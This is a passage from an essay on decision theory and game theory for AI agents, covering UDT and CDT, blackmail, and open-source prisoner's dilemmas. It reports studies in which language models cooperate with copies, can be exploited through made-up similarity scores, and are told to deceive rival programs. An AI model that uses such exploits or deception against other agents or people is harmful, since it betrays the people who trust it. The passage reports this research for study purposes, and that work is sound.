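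Sometimes investigating the problem makes the agent do worse. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the agent misses the million because it looks at the prediction before choosing. In other problems, such as a fine for the first guess, the penalty comes before the agent has any evidence. The combined procedure is also a decision theory, so Skalse's construction gives a game in which a rival does better.

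Staying open to new arguments also has a drawback, because a blackmailer has more reason to threaten someone who might reconsider than someone who can't.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track, and lists problems that remain mostly unsolved. For instance, UDT assumes that an agent has access to its own source code, which people lack.

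In another problem on the list, many UDT agents and a few CDT agents meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can tell who follows which theory. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and otherwise the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If 90% of the population follows UDT and cooperates, UDT agents average 0.8 and CDT agents average 1.8. UDT agents would do even worse by all defecting, since everyone would then get 0.

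If people keep replacing the poorer agents with copies of the richer ones, the share of CDT agents will grow. Once CDT agents make up more than half the population, UDT agents lose money on average by cooperating, so everyone defects and gets nothing. An agent designed for the original population would then face a different set of problems, partly because of how well its rivals did in that population.

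### Problems that opponents create

The main argument against judging problems by how often they occur now is that an agent's opponents can make a rare problem common. A hostile environment's weight in Υ depends on the length of its program, regardless of whether anyone would profit from building it.

In Schwarz's blackmail case, people who expect a victim to pay have a reason to send more threats. Some diagonal constructions also arise in ordinary conflicts. For example, if a guard waits at the exit a prisoner is most likely to use, the prisoner's predictable choice is the wrong one.

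Swindlers can exploit an agent that always pays in counterfactual mugging, because anyone can claim to be Omega and ask for $100. Each genuine game is worth $4,950 to the agent on average and each swindle costs it $100, so the policy loses money if there are more than 49.5 swindles for every genuine game. The sceptic with the Geiger counter had a similar worry. Stage magicians can make a tiger seem to appear from nowhere, so an AI should consider trickery before it rewrites itself to suit an apparent Omega.

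Copying makes an agent a more attractive target. Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a trick that gets $1 out of a particular agent. The trick isn't worth finding if there is only one such agent, but it earns $1,000,000 if a million copies all fall for it. An opponent with a copy can also practise on it in private until a trick works.

Copies also make Newcomblike problems more common, even without an opponent, because two agents that run on the same model tend to choose alike. In the similarity experiments from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, six of the nine language models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. Each result comes from only ten samples.

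Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. Three models, including Gemini, sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An opponent could exploit this by inventing a high score and then defecting.

Training can change how an agent handles such problems even if nobody has chosen a decision theory for it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports training Kimi K2.6 in play against copies of itself, with the same payoffs as in the population example. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at each problem, scored each attempt by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

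Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07, while each defector averages about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, although attempts would average 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. In 18 of 20 trials, it agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational, which it had never done before training. The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with few resources and don't know how strong it would be in ordinary training. But the result suggests a difficulty for Dai's plan to let agents work out decision theory later, since the problems they train on may already have influenced their conclusions.

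### Programs that read each other's code

An opponent that can read an agent's code has some of Omega's power. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other before they choose. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss two programs that can sustain cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma:

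- CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own.
- DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds none within a set length, it defects.

Two CliqueBots cooperate. Two DupocBots also cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough, although each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that a short enough proof exists. In both pairs, neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

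Facing CliqueBot or DupocBot is an unfair problem by the swap test. CliqueBot defects against a program that behaves identically to it but has an extra comment in its code. DupocBot defects against a cooperative program if the proof that it cooperates is too long. A simple program can therefore do better than a sophisticated one that makes the same choice. This resembles Omega's penalty for smartness, but it has a practical reason, since a player that cooperates without being able to verify its opponent's cooperation risks exploitation.

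Being more trusting can be costly. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved what happens when it meets DupocBot:

1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The proof system treats the two actions alike, so the programs must choose opposite actions.
2. DupocBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate, so it can't be the one that cooperates while the other defects.
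3. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the length limit.

Access to an opponent's code helps only if it reveals what the opponent will do. Suppose each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in this case, the only stable outcomes without randomisation are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible.

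Reading an opponent's code used to be of little use in these games. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have changed this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled.

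Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, then revise them after seeing the opponent's previous program. A model classified about 90% of the revisions as reacting to the opponent's program. Models told to use deception made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses, but didn't earn much more than their opponents. Models told to avoid deception mostly wrote defences. The study tested only two games, each with two players who could see all of each other's code. An agent that can hide its code may be harder to exploit.

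Opponents have little reason to build some of the invented problems. Newcomb's predictor gives away a million dollars, and whoever runs the anti-inductive coin game pays the most to people who bet against a streak. Omega could profit from fining smart agents $200, but only if they couldn't refuse to play. Blackmail and false claims of similarity are more likely because the opponent can profit even when the victim is free to refuse.
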